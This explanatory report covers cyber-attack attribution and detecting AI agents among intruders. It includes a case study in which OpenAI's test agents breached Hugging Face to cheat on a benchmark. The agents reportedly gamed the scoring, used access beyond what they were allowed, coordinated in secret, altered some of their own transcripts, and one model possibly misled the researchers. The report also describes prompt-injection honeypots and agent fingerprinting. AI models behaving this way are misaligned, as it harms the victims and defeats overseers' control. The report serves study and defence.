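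In December 2016, the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security published a report on long-running hacking operations against American organisations. News reports then wrongly said that Russian hackers had got into Burlington Electric, a Vermont utility. A company laptop had contacted an internet address on the government's list, but innocent computers contacted that address too. Fisher (2024), in *Premature Attribution*, uses these events to show how hard it is to identify the source of an attack, let alone the attacker's intentions. The error came from treating one weak indicator as a conclusion, which is why TrendAI gives a single address such a low grade.

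These cases show that analysts make errors, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would need to test whether analysts are well calibrated, for example by collecting all the conclusions they had called "very likely" and checking whether 80 to 95 percent were true. A weather forecaster can do this after a few months, because everyone finds out whether it rained. No such study of cyber attribution appears to have been published.

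Officials have nevertheless described their standards as very high. Leaders of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that official attribution required 95 to 100 percent confidence, according to ITPro's *Five Eyes and US governments finally confirm Russia was behind Ukrainian government*. Rob Joyce, the cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, said in SC Media's *Nation state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks* that a White House attribution meant "100 percent" confidence, although the American scale stops at 99 percent. These statements may describe a careful process, but they are claims about how sure officials feel, and outsiders have no list of results to check them against.

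### Why nobody knows the error rate

It is hard to measure how often analysts are right, mainly because confirmed answers are rare. Accused governments usually deny responsibility whether or not they are guilty, so a denial is little help. Trials could test the evidence, but foreign intelligence officers seldom appear in an American court, and an indictment without a trial is only another accusation.

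A small number of confirmed cases is also weaker evidence of a method's reliability than it seems. Suppose investigators could check 20 attributions and all 20 were correct. A method that was wrong 14 percent of the time would still produce that result about one time in 20, so a reader could not safely conclude that the method was 95 percent reliable.

The confirmed cases are also likely to be the easy ones. In *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), quoted by Eichensehr, ODNI says that almost all successful attributions came from finding and exploiting the attackers' own security mistakes. Wang Dong, for example, used the same nickname in his private life and at work. Investigators learn much less about intruders who avoid such mistakes, so a success rate based on cases like Wang's would probably overstate analysts' success with careful intruders.

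Analysts also build on one another's attributions, which can spread mistakes. Suppose a firm wrongly attributes the Hamburg theft to Marek and publishes the intruder's habits as his. A second firm then finds a theft in Antwerp by someone with the same habits and attributes it to Marek as well. A third cites both. Three firms now agree, but all of them are relying on the first firm's mistake. Unit 42 tries to avoid this by looking for independent corroboration and going back to original technical reports, but an analyst may be unable to tell what another firm based its conclusion on.

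Some practitioners judge a grouping of intrusions by whether it predicts future ones. Grindal and colleagues quote a 2010 article from the training organisation SANS, which proposed this as the best test of whether analysts have chosen the right indicators. If investigators expect the next theft to start from a certain server and it does, they have learned something about the intruder. But the prediction would have worked just as well if they had misidentified the intruder. A good record of prediction is therefore much stronger evidence that analysts have grouped the intrusions correctly than that they have named the right person or state.

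The technical ability to trace intruders has probably improved. In 2010, the US deputy defence secretary wrote that identifying an attacker might take months, "if identification is possible at all". By 2012, the defence secretary was describing significant advances, and public accusations became much more common after 2016. But intruders also have an incentive to improve, and the rise in accusations does not by itself show that they have become more accurate.

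### Do known enemies crowd out other explanations?

In *Attribution and Knowledge Creation Assemblages in Cybersecurity Politics* (2021), Florian Egloff and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argue that investigators' existing knowledge and assumptions make them more likely to reach some answers than others. Investigators can then focus on known enemies and overlook other explanations. An analyst who has spent years studying Russian groups has a detailed file on each of them, but no file on a group that nobody has described. When a new intrusion slightly resembles the activity in one of those files, the known group may look like the best answer only because the analyst has no other candidate.

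Jim Richberg, ODNI's manager for cyber intelligence, said in C4ISRNET's *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US* (2018) that analysts without direct forensic proof could still point to similar past cases, an actor's known motives and a plausible political context. He thought they owed policymakers a judgement even if they reached only moderate confidence. All three kinds of evidence favour suspects the analysts already know.

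Practitioners can reply that known groups are often guilty, just as police are right to consider a gang that has already robbed the same street ten times. Firms can also keep a provisional label on a cluster when the resemblance is too weak to tie it to a known group. Before promoting a cluster, Unit 42 looks for contradictory evidence and considers whether the intruder chose victims to implicate someone else. By saying "moderate confidence", Richberg also warns readers that the attribution could be wrong.

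This reply is convincing for a new group that resembles older ones, such as another criminal gang or another state's hackers, because provisional labels let analysts say they have found someone new. It is less convincing against the broader criticism that analysts consider too few kinds of actor that could be responsible. Resemblance is also a weak guide because many groups share tools and habits, and some, as Saha and colleagues note, use common tools to obscure attribution.

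### A suspect with almost no history

AI agents acting without instructions are a new kind of suspect, with no obvious place in the published procedures. Unit 42 labels its clusters by motive, as state-sponsored, criminal, a mixture of the two, or unknown. An agent that broke into a database while looking for freight prices had no criminal or political motive. Analysts would have to label it "unknown", and Unit 42 requires them to know a group's motive before giving it a permanent name.

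The usual six months of observation may not help either, because an agent may run for one night and never again. If it does run again, it may behave differently, and Unit 42 treats a sudden change of methods as a sign that there may be more than one actor. The exception for major incidents that yield a lot of good data may suit agents better than the normal rule.

The lack of past cases also makes likelihood hard to estimate. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the traces in Rotterdam are 20 times as probable if an agent acted uninstructed as under any other explanation. If uninstructed agents cause one such intrusion in 1,000, the chance that one caused this intrusion is about 2 percent. If they cause one in 20, it is about 51 percent. In American terms, the same evidence supports either "almost no chance" or "roughly even chance". Analysts have some idea of how often familiar criminals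 cause such intrusions, but nobody has a reliable figure for uninstructed agents. An analyst who has only this kind of evidence should say so and report low confidence.

Analysts who have never seen an AI agent act without instructions may not consider that possibility and may blame a familiar state instead. After a few famous cases, they may suspect agents too readily, which would help a human thief escape blame. Considering both explanations from the start is a partial safeguard, provided that analysts then look for evidence that would distinguish them.

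Direct evidence can make up for the missing history. Suppose investigators obtain complete records of what Marek asked for and what his agent did, and those records are 10,000 times as probable if the agent acted uninstructed as they are if it didn't. Even with the lower starting figure of one in 1,000, the probability that the agent acted uninstructed rises to about 91 percent. With a new kind of suspect, investigators therefore have more to gain from finding such records than from comparing the intrusion with earlier ones.

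## How was the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face traced to OpenAI's agents?

In July 2026, Hugging Face discovered that an intruder had been in its systems. It could soon describe what the intruder had done but did not know who was responsible. A week after the intrusion ended, OpenAI realised that the intruder was a large group of its own AI agents, which it had been testing. The two companies made the connection by comparing a few ordinary indicators, and the detailed records of the agents' actions became useful only after that.

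### What Hugging Face knew on 16 July

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, three days after the intrusion ended. The company wrote that an autonomous agent framework had run the whole campaign, apparently with a harness designed for security research. Its evidence was a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but their safety rules blocked requests that contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days.

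This was a good answer at the tactical level. Hugging Face knew how the intruder had got in, which credentials (passwords and digital keys) it had taken and which systems it had reached. But Hugging Face had recognised only the type of harness. It did not know which model the harness was running, and it named no operator.

The agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had never released and had deliberately made less likely to refuse harmful tasks, so that the test would show its full abilities. Hugging Face had suggested two other possibilities, that someone had bypassed the safety rules of a commercial model or was using a downloadable model without such rules. An analyst who considered only these two published possibilities would have reached the wrong answer even after handling the evidence perfectly.

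Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It went to the FBI before OpenAI told it about the agents, according to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which summarises Reuters reporting.

On 20 July, Hugging Face was still treating the case as an attack that somebody had started on purpose. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, thought the company had caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). According to the same article, the company had found no sign in its analysis of a human starting or directing the attack. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the company may not yet have settled whether a human started it.

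### How OpenAI arrived at the same case

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the intrusion on 17 July, but only as a customer and possible victim. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the company wanted to know whether the intruder had reached any of its data.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Staff linked the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether AI agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software, but did not yet see a connection with Hugging Face. The alert concerned a separate intrusion, in which agents were now getting into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says that this did not contribute to the intrusion at Hugging Face. Investigating it, however, led OpenAI to discover its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

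The investigation led staff to an outside account where agents had been storing files. The account belonged to a user of a company that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the intrusion into its systems. It said its investigators had also found the Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of one of OpenAI's servers.

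Published accounts differ on some dates. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, drew on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference and places the first contact on 16 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* can be read as saying that OpenAI also recognised its agent that day. Reuters' sources had said only that OpenAI recognised it after Hugging Face's post. The date of 20 July for the match is fairly secure, because Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, independently told Reuters that the companies did not discuss the matter until about then.

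### Three overlaps

The table lists what the companies had in common on 20 July. The last column gives one way each overlap could have arisen if the companies had been investigating two different intruders.

| Overlap | OpenAI's side | Hugging Face's side | How two intruders could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two credentials | Found in the files that agents had stored | Already replaced after the intrusion | Both picked up the same leaked credentials |
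| A hostname | Belonged to a server that agents used during tests | Appeared in the investigation | Hugging Face's intruder was also attacking OpenAI |
| The Organization 1 account | Agents had stored files there | Appeared in the investigation | Both used an account whose credentials had leaked |

The agents began with Hugging Face credentials that were openly available on the internet, so an unrelated thief could have found the same ones. The agents later took other credentials from inside Hugging Face's systems, which an unrelated thief would have been much less likely to have. OpenAI wrote only that the overlap in credentials made a shared incident possible.

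The overlaps were also not fully independent. OpenAI had found the credentials in the Organization 1 account, so a stranger who came across the account might have found them too. The hostname was therefore especially valuable, because it came from OpenAI's own network and Hugging Face already had it in its evidence when OpenAI got in touch about the credentials. Any one of these overlaps might have been a coincidence, but it is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three.

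All three overlaps belong at the infrastructure corner of the Diamond Model, and analysts would have compared the traces of two human intruders in the same way. Nobody had to recognise a model's style of working or guess its motive.

However, the match could not show that OpenAI's agents were the intruder. An outsider might have broken into OpenAI's test systems and attacked Hugging Face from there, as the thief in the Rotterdam case worked through a dental practice in Leeds. To rule this out, investigators needed the records of the agents' runs, which contain each agent's task, its actions and the reasoning it wrote as it worked. OpenAI's staff could tell from the match which records to check.

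A shared operator and victim would not have been enough to link two incidents either. In May, other OpenAI agents had used leaked Hugging Face credentials during unrelated work, and OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected with the July intrusion.

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July without mentioning the three overlaps, so readers at first had to take the match on trust. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies described materially different routes into Hugging Face. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the difference to each company describing the same intrusion from its own side. The later technical reports support this explanation.

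### What the later reports added

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the detailed timeline that Hugging Face published on 27 July. The company reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, an average of roughly 160 an hour over four and a half days. It sorted them into some 6,280 clusters, which here means groups of related actions within one intrusion, not activity clusters. Most of the actions failed, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

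Much of this evidence came from a machine that a third party had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents had taken over the machine and were working through it. Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from it while stopping the intrusion, then compared them with its own. Investigators seldom get an intruder's own record of its work. The timeline starts on 9 July because of this machine, although the agents did not get into Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. The total covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, so the true number is probably higher.

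By 16 July, Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events but could not name the intruder. By 27 July it could, although its log had hardly grown, because OpenAI, which had the rest of the evidence, had come forward.

OpenAI's description of the models also became more precise. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the intrusion to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had launched that month, and a more capable unreleased model. In August it said that there were two models and that the unreleased one had carried out most of the intrusion. OpenAI had trained that model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

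Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, organisations that study risks from AI, published a separate investigation of the agents' behaviour, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They estimated that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the unreleased model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, but could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

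Outsiders would have struggled to identify the unreleased model from its behaviour, because they had no examples of its work to compare with the traces at Hugging Face. Searching OpenAI's customer accounts would not have helped either, because no customer was involved.

OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on the test and meant them to work separately. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 of them had communicated through an improvised message board on a shared server. These agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began.

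Hugging Face's timeline had referred to "the agent", in the singular. To the company, hundreds of agents that shared tools and credentials looked like one intruder. Mandiant had estimated the size of APT1's staff partly from the amount of work they did, but that method would not have worked here, because either one fast agent or several hundred slower ones could have carried out 17,600 actions in that time.

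Wijk and colleagues relied on data that OpenAI gave them, mainly a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs. To check whether any agents were missing, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. But most transcripts had small gaps, and agents had altered parts of some.

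The three researchers also had far more material than they could read in six days, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not notice for some time, and the researchers could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The main finding, that hundreds of agents took part in the intrusion, is probably correct, because it agrees with OpenAI's account and the researchers could trace individual messages to individual agents. The exact counts and the descriptions of what the agents were thinking are less certain.

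### How the account of the motive changed

OpenAI wrote in its July announcement that the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions to the test. Hugging Face gave the same explanation in its timeline, but the two accounts were not independent, because OpenAI had contributed to the timeline. The agents' choice of targets supported the explanation, since the only customer content they opened was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym.

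Wijk and colleagues came to a different conclusion in August. They found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

In ExploitGym, an agent must break into a target program by using one particular weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that roughly 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not allow a break-in. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

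Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flags without breaking into anything. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained a flag and fail them if they used the wrong method. So they wanted to know exactly how the scorer worked, and they expected Hugging Face to have records of other ExploitGym runs that might contain clues.

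The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent got its flag, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The choice of targets could not have revealed this difference, because an agent looking for solutions would have gone to the same datasets as an agent looking for clues about the scoring. The agents' messages and written reasoning distinguished the two explanations, and OpenAI held nearly all of that evidence. The newer explanation also fits the agents' behaviour better, because agents that already had the flags would have had little reason to steal them.

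Learning about the scorer may not have been every agent's motive, since 700 agents could have had a mixture of aims. Wijk and colleagues wrote only that it seemed to be the more important motive. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, described the agents as trying to steal solutions. The researchers had not seen that report before it came out, so neither document was written in response to the other.

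In both accounts, the agents were trying to cheat on a test, so the difference does not change who was responsible. But if they were looking for information about the scorer, removing the solutions from Hugging Face would probably not have been enough to prevent the break-in.

### What if OpenAI had not looked, or had not spoken?

Hugging Face might have suspected OpenAI on its own. On 21 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Delangue wrote that his company had suspected the attack "might have come from a frontier lab, given the sophistication of the agent" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Frontier labs are the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

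Hugging Face had not mentioned this suspicion in its disclosure on 16 July, and Delangue's comment about "initiating humans" on 20 July suggests a different one. The company may have kept the suspicion to itself, which would have been sensible because sophistication is weak evidence and only a few companies fit the description. Or Delangue may have meant that someone else was misusing a frontier lab's model, which was one of the two possibilities in the disclosure. But Delangue (2026) wrote the post after working with OpenAI for 24 hours, and people easily remember their earlier guesses as more accurate than they were. The suspicion cannot count as a successful attribution unless the company wrote it down before 20 July.

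The hostname was a much better lead than the agent's sophistication. But if Hugging Face had followed it without hearing from OpenAI, it might well have concluded that OpenAI was another victim, since an intruder may have information about several targets. This would have been partly true, because the agents had broken into the server with that hostname. Hugging Face would then have had to ask OpenAI, which could honestly have said that it knew of no involvement if it had not yet examined its records.

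OpenAI had overlooked earlier signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to agents in an ExploitGym test and decided the test did not need to stop. In early July, agents overloaded the shared server and OpenAI took it offline, but the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. OpenAI's own systems already held records of the attack when the company contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer ten days later.

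The Record doubted whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's investigation began with its own alert and found the Hugging Face credentials in its own search. OpenAI would therefore probably have contacted Hugging Face in any case, but it learned only from Hugging Face that the two companies were dealing with the same intruder.

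If OpenAI had found the credentials and said nothing, investigators would probably have needed legal powers to get further. The FBI could have sought records from Modal, Organization 1 and eventually OpenAI. Investigators might still have traced the intrusion to OpenAI's agents, but it would have taken longer, and someone would first have had to treat the hostname as a reason to investigate OpenAI rather than warn it.

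In the meantime, criminals would have been obvious suspects. Earlier in July, the security company Sysdig had reported what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack, so analysts would have had a similar case to point to. The choice of datasets should have made them doubt that explanation, because extortionists have little use for material about a cybersecurity test. But they might then have suspected a rival AI company or a foreign state that wanted the material. They could easily have missed the true explanation, that agents taking the test were trying to cheat on it.

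Some of these mistakes could have had serious consequences. Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. He is imagining a correct attribution, but a mistaken attribution to China could have caused the same crisis, and on 16 July Hugging Face could not have disproved it.

OpenAI had reasons to keep quiet. According to CTech, its executives were preparing for a possible stock market listing. After OpenAI came forward, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed it, and Schneier asked why nobody was prosecuting it under the main American law against computer intrusion. But OpenAI could expect to be identified anyway, because Hugging Face had its hostname and the FBI had a report of the crime. An operator whose name appeared nowhere in the victim's evidence would have had much less reason to come forward.

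## Can the traces show that an AI agent was acting and not a person?

Hugging Face could tell from its logs that an agent framework had run the intrusion, but many victims will have less evidence. In the Rotterdam case, investigators might have only the freight company's record of which commands arrived from the Warsaw server and when. They would have to decide whether the commands were typed by Marek, issued by an AI agent, or sent by an ordinary script, a program that carries out steps someone wrote in advance. They need to settle this before they can ask whether an agent acted without instructions.

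A script can run as fast and as long as an agent, so signs of automation can rule out a person typing without showing that an agent was involved. To show that, investigators need signs that something read the results of each step and adapted to them. A person can do this too, but more slowly, so the best evidence is a sensible response to an unexpected result, made faster than a person could have read that result.

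### Speed, hours and habits

Posting speed can rule out a human typist. *Autoreflection* (2026) examines an account called eudaemon_0 on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. The account wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly half the gaps between comments were under five seconds, and 19 percent were under one second. Some comments of more than 500 characters appeared milliseconds apart. Nobody types that fast, but a person could have prepared the comments and had a script post them.

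Average speed is weaker evidence that an AI agent was acting. The actions at Hugging Face came about 22 seconds apart on average, a pace that a team of people working in shifts could have kept up. Many simultaneous sessions are also weaker evidence, because a simple script can open 50 connections even though one person cannot type in 50 windows at once.

The commands are more useful for ruling out a script. Elastic, a security company, lists habits from the Hugging Face intrusion that looked more like an agent's than a careful person's. The intruder repeated actions that had already succeeded, and it followed skilled steps with malformed or pointless commands. Its searches also contained terms from the cybersecurity test it was taking.

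Most of these habits have other explanations. Two people on a team may repeat each other's work, and a beginner may run an expert's tool and then mistype the next command. Elastic recommends treating the habits as context for other evidence. That seems right, because Elastic gives no figures for how often human intruders also show them.

### Posting intervals on Moltbook

Moltbook's agents were supposed to act by themselves, but people could prompt them at any time. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to use timing to distinguish what agents did by themselves from what people prompted. Most of the agents used a harness called OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and that a person's prompts would make the intervals less regular.

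Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours give a coefficient of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same 4-hour average but give a coefficient well above 1.

The test required at least five posts, and only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had that many. Li classified 15.3 percent of the eligible accounts as autonomous because their coefficient was below 0.5, and 54.8 percent as human-influenced because theirs was above 1. The other 29.9 percent were unclear.

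Nobody knew which of these accounts were autonomous and which were human-influenced, so Li could not calculate an error rate. The timing results showed no association with promotional language in the posts or with the profiles of the accounts' owners. Li therefore relied mainly on a 44-hour shutdown of the site to check the timing method, because operators had to reconnect their agents afterward. According to one passage, human-influenced accounts came back first, and 87.7 percent of the accounts posting in the first six hours had irregular timing. According to another, scheduled agents resumed before people did, and the autonomous share rose to 47.9 percent over the days after the restart. Both figures could be correct, since they cover different periods, but the passages contradict each other about who returned first. The shutdown is weak evidence for the method if either order would have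 counted as confirmation.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. It examined 100 of the most active Moltbook accounts and found that 99 acted at irregular intervals. But it concluded that these accounts were automated, because the typical gaps between their actions were under four minutes, and often under one. This finding does not directly refute Li, who counted only posts, because it also covers comments, which depend on what other accounts write. An automated account can also receive prompts from a person. Still, irregular timing is clearly not enough to show that a person was involved.

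Regular timing does not show independence either. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an agent can follow its schedule and still say what its operator wants. The method would also be hard to apply to an intrusion, because an agent breaking into a network has no reason to wait four hours between steps, and its timing depends on how quickly each command finishes.

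Ordinary automation was common even on a site meant for agents. Li found that four accounts had written about 32 percent of all comments, almost entirely on one day. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concluded that one person's script controlled all four. The timing is good evidence that the accounts were coordinated, but their comments were more varied than usual, which Li acknowledges is evidence against a single operator.

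### Decoys that catch agents

Investigators can learn more if they prepare the place where the intruder will leave traces. A honeypot is a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what visitors do. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) added a prompt injection to a honeypot. A prompt injection is a set of instructions placed where a language model will read them, in the hope that it will obey. A script should ignore these instructions, and a person should need several seconds to read and answer them.

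Palisade Research first tested its own agents, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and typically answered within 1.7 seconds. Most ordinary bots that attacked the public decoys were just as fast, so speed helped distinguish agents from people only after the text had ruled out scripts.

Over about three months, decoys at ten internet addresses recorded 8,130,731 attempts. Reworr and Volkov flagged eight as possible agents. In one of their two published examples, the visitor obeyed the decoy's text but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and the researchers thought this visitor was probably a person. They published no error rates. A test that wrongly flags one attempt in a million would produce about eight false alarms in a sample this size. A script is unlikely to give the right answer by accident even that often, so curious people are probably the main source of error.

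The 1.7-second figure may not suit newer agents, which may reason at length before acting. They also recognise prompt injections more often. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) tested an injection that asked agents to send their model's name to a certain address. In 30 runs with five models, no agent sent its model's true name. In the 21 runs where nothing else had revealed that the machine was a decoy, every agent identified the text as a prompt injection during the attack, and 12 then called the machine a trap.

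The agents still sent 27 messages to the address. Although the names in them were false, the messages might have been enough for investigators who only wanted to distinguish an agent from a script. But an agent could ignore the text completely, so a lack of response is poor evidence that no agent was there.

Decoys (honeypots) are also more likely to catch agents that haven't been told how to recognise them. According to Pasquini and colleagues, an AI attacker called Rouxii correctly identified publicly available honeypots 97 percent of the time when its instructions listed what to look for, but only 19 percent without that list. Better decoys may partly make up for this weakness. In *Honeyval* (2026), decoys that used a language model to write their replies received about 2.6 times as many requests from attacking agents as decoys that followed fixed rules, which gave defenders more behaviour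 to study.

### Recognising a particular agent or model

Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made identification part of the service. To get what looked like valuable credentials, an agent had to name its model in a form and then write short texts, such as a log entry explaining a planned change. The researchers took the first plausible name it gave, ignoring names that agents often use in place of their own, such as those of retired models. This method identified the right model in 84 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the decoy.

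When there was no usable name, the agent's writing was compared with samples from 15 models. Writing style alone identified the right model about half the time, compared with about 7 percent for a random guess. Using the name where possible and style otherwise raised accuracy to between 90 and 92 percent, even for harnesses or tasks missing from the samples.

They identified the harness separately, through behaviour that the model does not normally control. For example, they used a decoy to leave a request unanswered for 150 seconds and see when the harness would stop waiting, and to check whether the harness ran several commands at once or one after another.

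The researchers then told six models to give a false name, and the agents did so in 92 percent of runs. The accuracy of the declared names fell from 95 to 8 percent, but identification by style was still right 77 percent of the time. The researchers could recover most of the lost accuracy by ignoring any name that was not on their list of known models. This worked because none of the false names were on the list, and an operator could easily choose one that was.

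Every visitor in these experiments was an agent, and a person could also enter a model's name in the form, so the results do not show how well the decoys would separate agents from people. Several other studies with high scores have the same limitation.

*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project. The agents' most distinctive feature overall was how they wrote the messages describing their changes. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) used encrypted traffic, where an observer can see the size and timing of messages but cannot read them. An agent that searches the web produces a different traffic pattern from one that draws a picture.

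The table compares the results. The F1 score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases the test finds, and a perfect score is 100 percent.

| Study | Evidence | What it tells apart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghaleb | 33,580 pull requests | Five coding agents | F1 of 97.2% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Traffic between users and agents | 50 agents | F1 of 86.6% |
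| Pasquini and colleagues | Names and writing left at decoys | 15 models | 90–92% correct |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Timing and handling of data at a decoy | Four harnesses | 92% correct |

Ghaleb's overall score is high partly because one agent, OpenAI's Codex, wrote 65 percent of the pull requests and was easy to recognise. The test correctly identified only 57 percent of the pull requests by Claude Code, the rarest agent in the sample, and mistook most of the rest for the work of another agent, Devin.

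The observer in Zhang and colleagues' study sits between the user and the agent, as an internet provider does. A hacked freight company sees only the traffic that reaches its own systems. Investigators in Rotterdam could use this method only if somebody had recorded Marek's own traffic, and they would probably find such a recording only if they already suspected him.

Shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer, are closer to what a victim's logs contain. Pasquini and colleagues describe a system called Trace that used these commands to identify the correct model family in 98 percent of sessions. But Trace chose among only seven models in a single scenario, and it was not designed to identify the harness.

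Studies of agents that browse the web show why the model and the harness need separate tests. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) ran three open-source agents on the same model, so any differences between them came from the rest of their software. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) instead tries to identify the model, and assumes that the website has already identified its visitor as an agent.

Even a clear resemblance may lead investigators to the wrong model. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten coding agents and could identify them by their habits, but found that similar models behaved more alike, as did models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Investigators who see a famous model's habits may be looking at a cheaper model that learned from it.

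### Finding a few agents among many people

Fewer studies compare agents directly with people. *FP-Agent* (2026) distinguished seven browsing agents from people, and from one another, by how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. A commercial detector from Cloudflare recognised only one of the seven. These behavioural differences are useful to a website, but an intruder who sends commands to a server leaves no mouse movements.

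How far investigators can trust such a test depends on how common agents are. Suppose agents carry out 1 in 100 intrusions, and a test catches 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. Among 10,000 intrusions, the results would be:

| | Flagged as an agent | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Person or script | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

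Only 90 of the 585 flagged intrusions involve an agent, so about 15 percent of the test's flags are correct. If agents carried out half of all intrusions, about 95 percent of its flags would be correct. Investigators could also run a second, equally accurate test on the 585 flagged cases. If the two tests made independent mistakes, about 77 percent of the intrusions that both flagged would involve agents. But two tests that rely on speed would tend to make the same mistakes, because both would flag a fast script as an agent.

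Real data from software research shows the same problem. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human to the earlier collection. The test reached an F1 score of 89 percent on equal numbers of pull requests from agents and people. This is a good result, but the equal split made the task easier than it would be in a project where most contributors are people.

Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent or Human?*, tested detectors on agent and human commits, or saved changes to code, in the proportions they found in practice. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects and removed labels that gave agents away. The test set held about 2.7 million recent commits, of which agents had written 5.9 percent. Given a random agent commit and a random human commit, the best detector gave the agent's commit the higher score about 86 percent of the time. But only 33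 percent of the commits it flagged came from agents. It caught about half of the agents' commits, and its results imply that it wrongly flagged about 6 percent of human ones.

These detectors relied heavily on the length of the message describing each change. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words, compared with 10 for people working on the same projects. When Horikawa and colleagues compared commits of similar size, the best detector ranked Claude Code's commit above the human one only 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An operator could remove much of this evidence by asking for shorter messages.

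Some of the apparent false alarms may have been correct, because "human" meant only that a commit had no recognised sign of AI assistance. Ghaleb found that at least 5 percent of the supposedly human pull requests in that collection disclosed the use of an agent. Mislabelled cases could make a detector look worse than it is, and they give researchers a less reliable sample of human work to learn from.

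These studies concern ordinary programming, where nobody needed to hide. Most intruders would rather not be recognised, so similar methods will probably be less accurate in investigations, unless the intruder is as careless as the agents at Hugging Face.

### Signatures age and the categories blur

In a report on detecting AI agents that carry out cyber attacks, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that any signature of such agents will be hard to establish and short-lived. Agents can vary their methods from job to job, and their behavior may change whenever someone updates the model or harness. This is a forecast about intrusions, and the researchers had little direct evidence for it.

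Horikawa and colleagues' results support part of it. One of their detectors initially ranked commits by GitHub's Copilot agent above human ones 83 percent of the time. Within ten months this fell to 61 percent, as fewer of Copilot's messages followed a standard template. Performance later recovered, so signatures do not simply weaken over time. The detectors also did worse on agents missing from their training data. The best method overall was right only 52 percent of the time for Claude Code when trained without examples of that agent.

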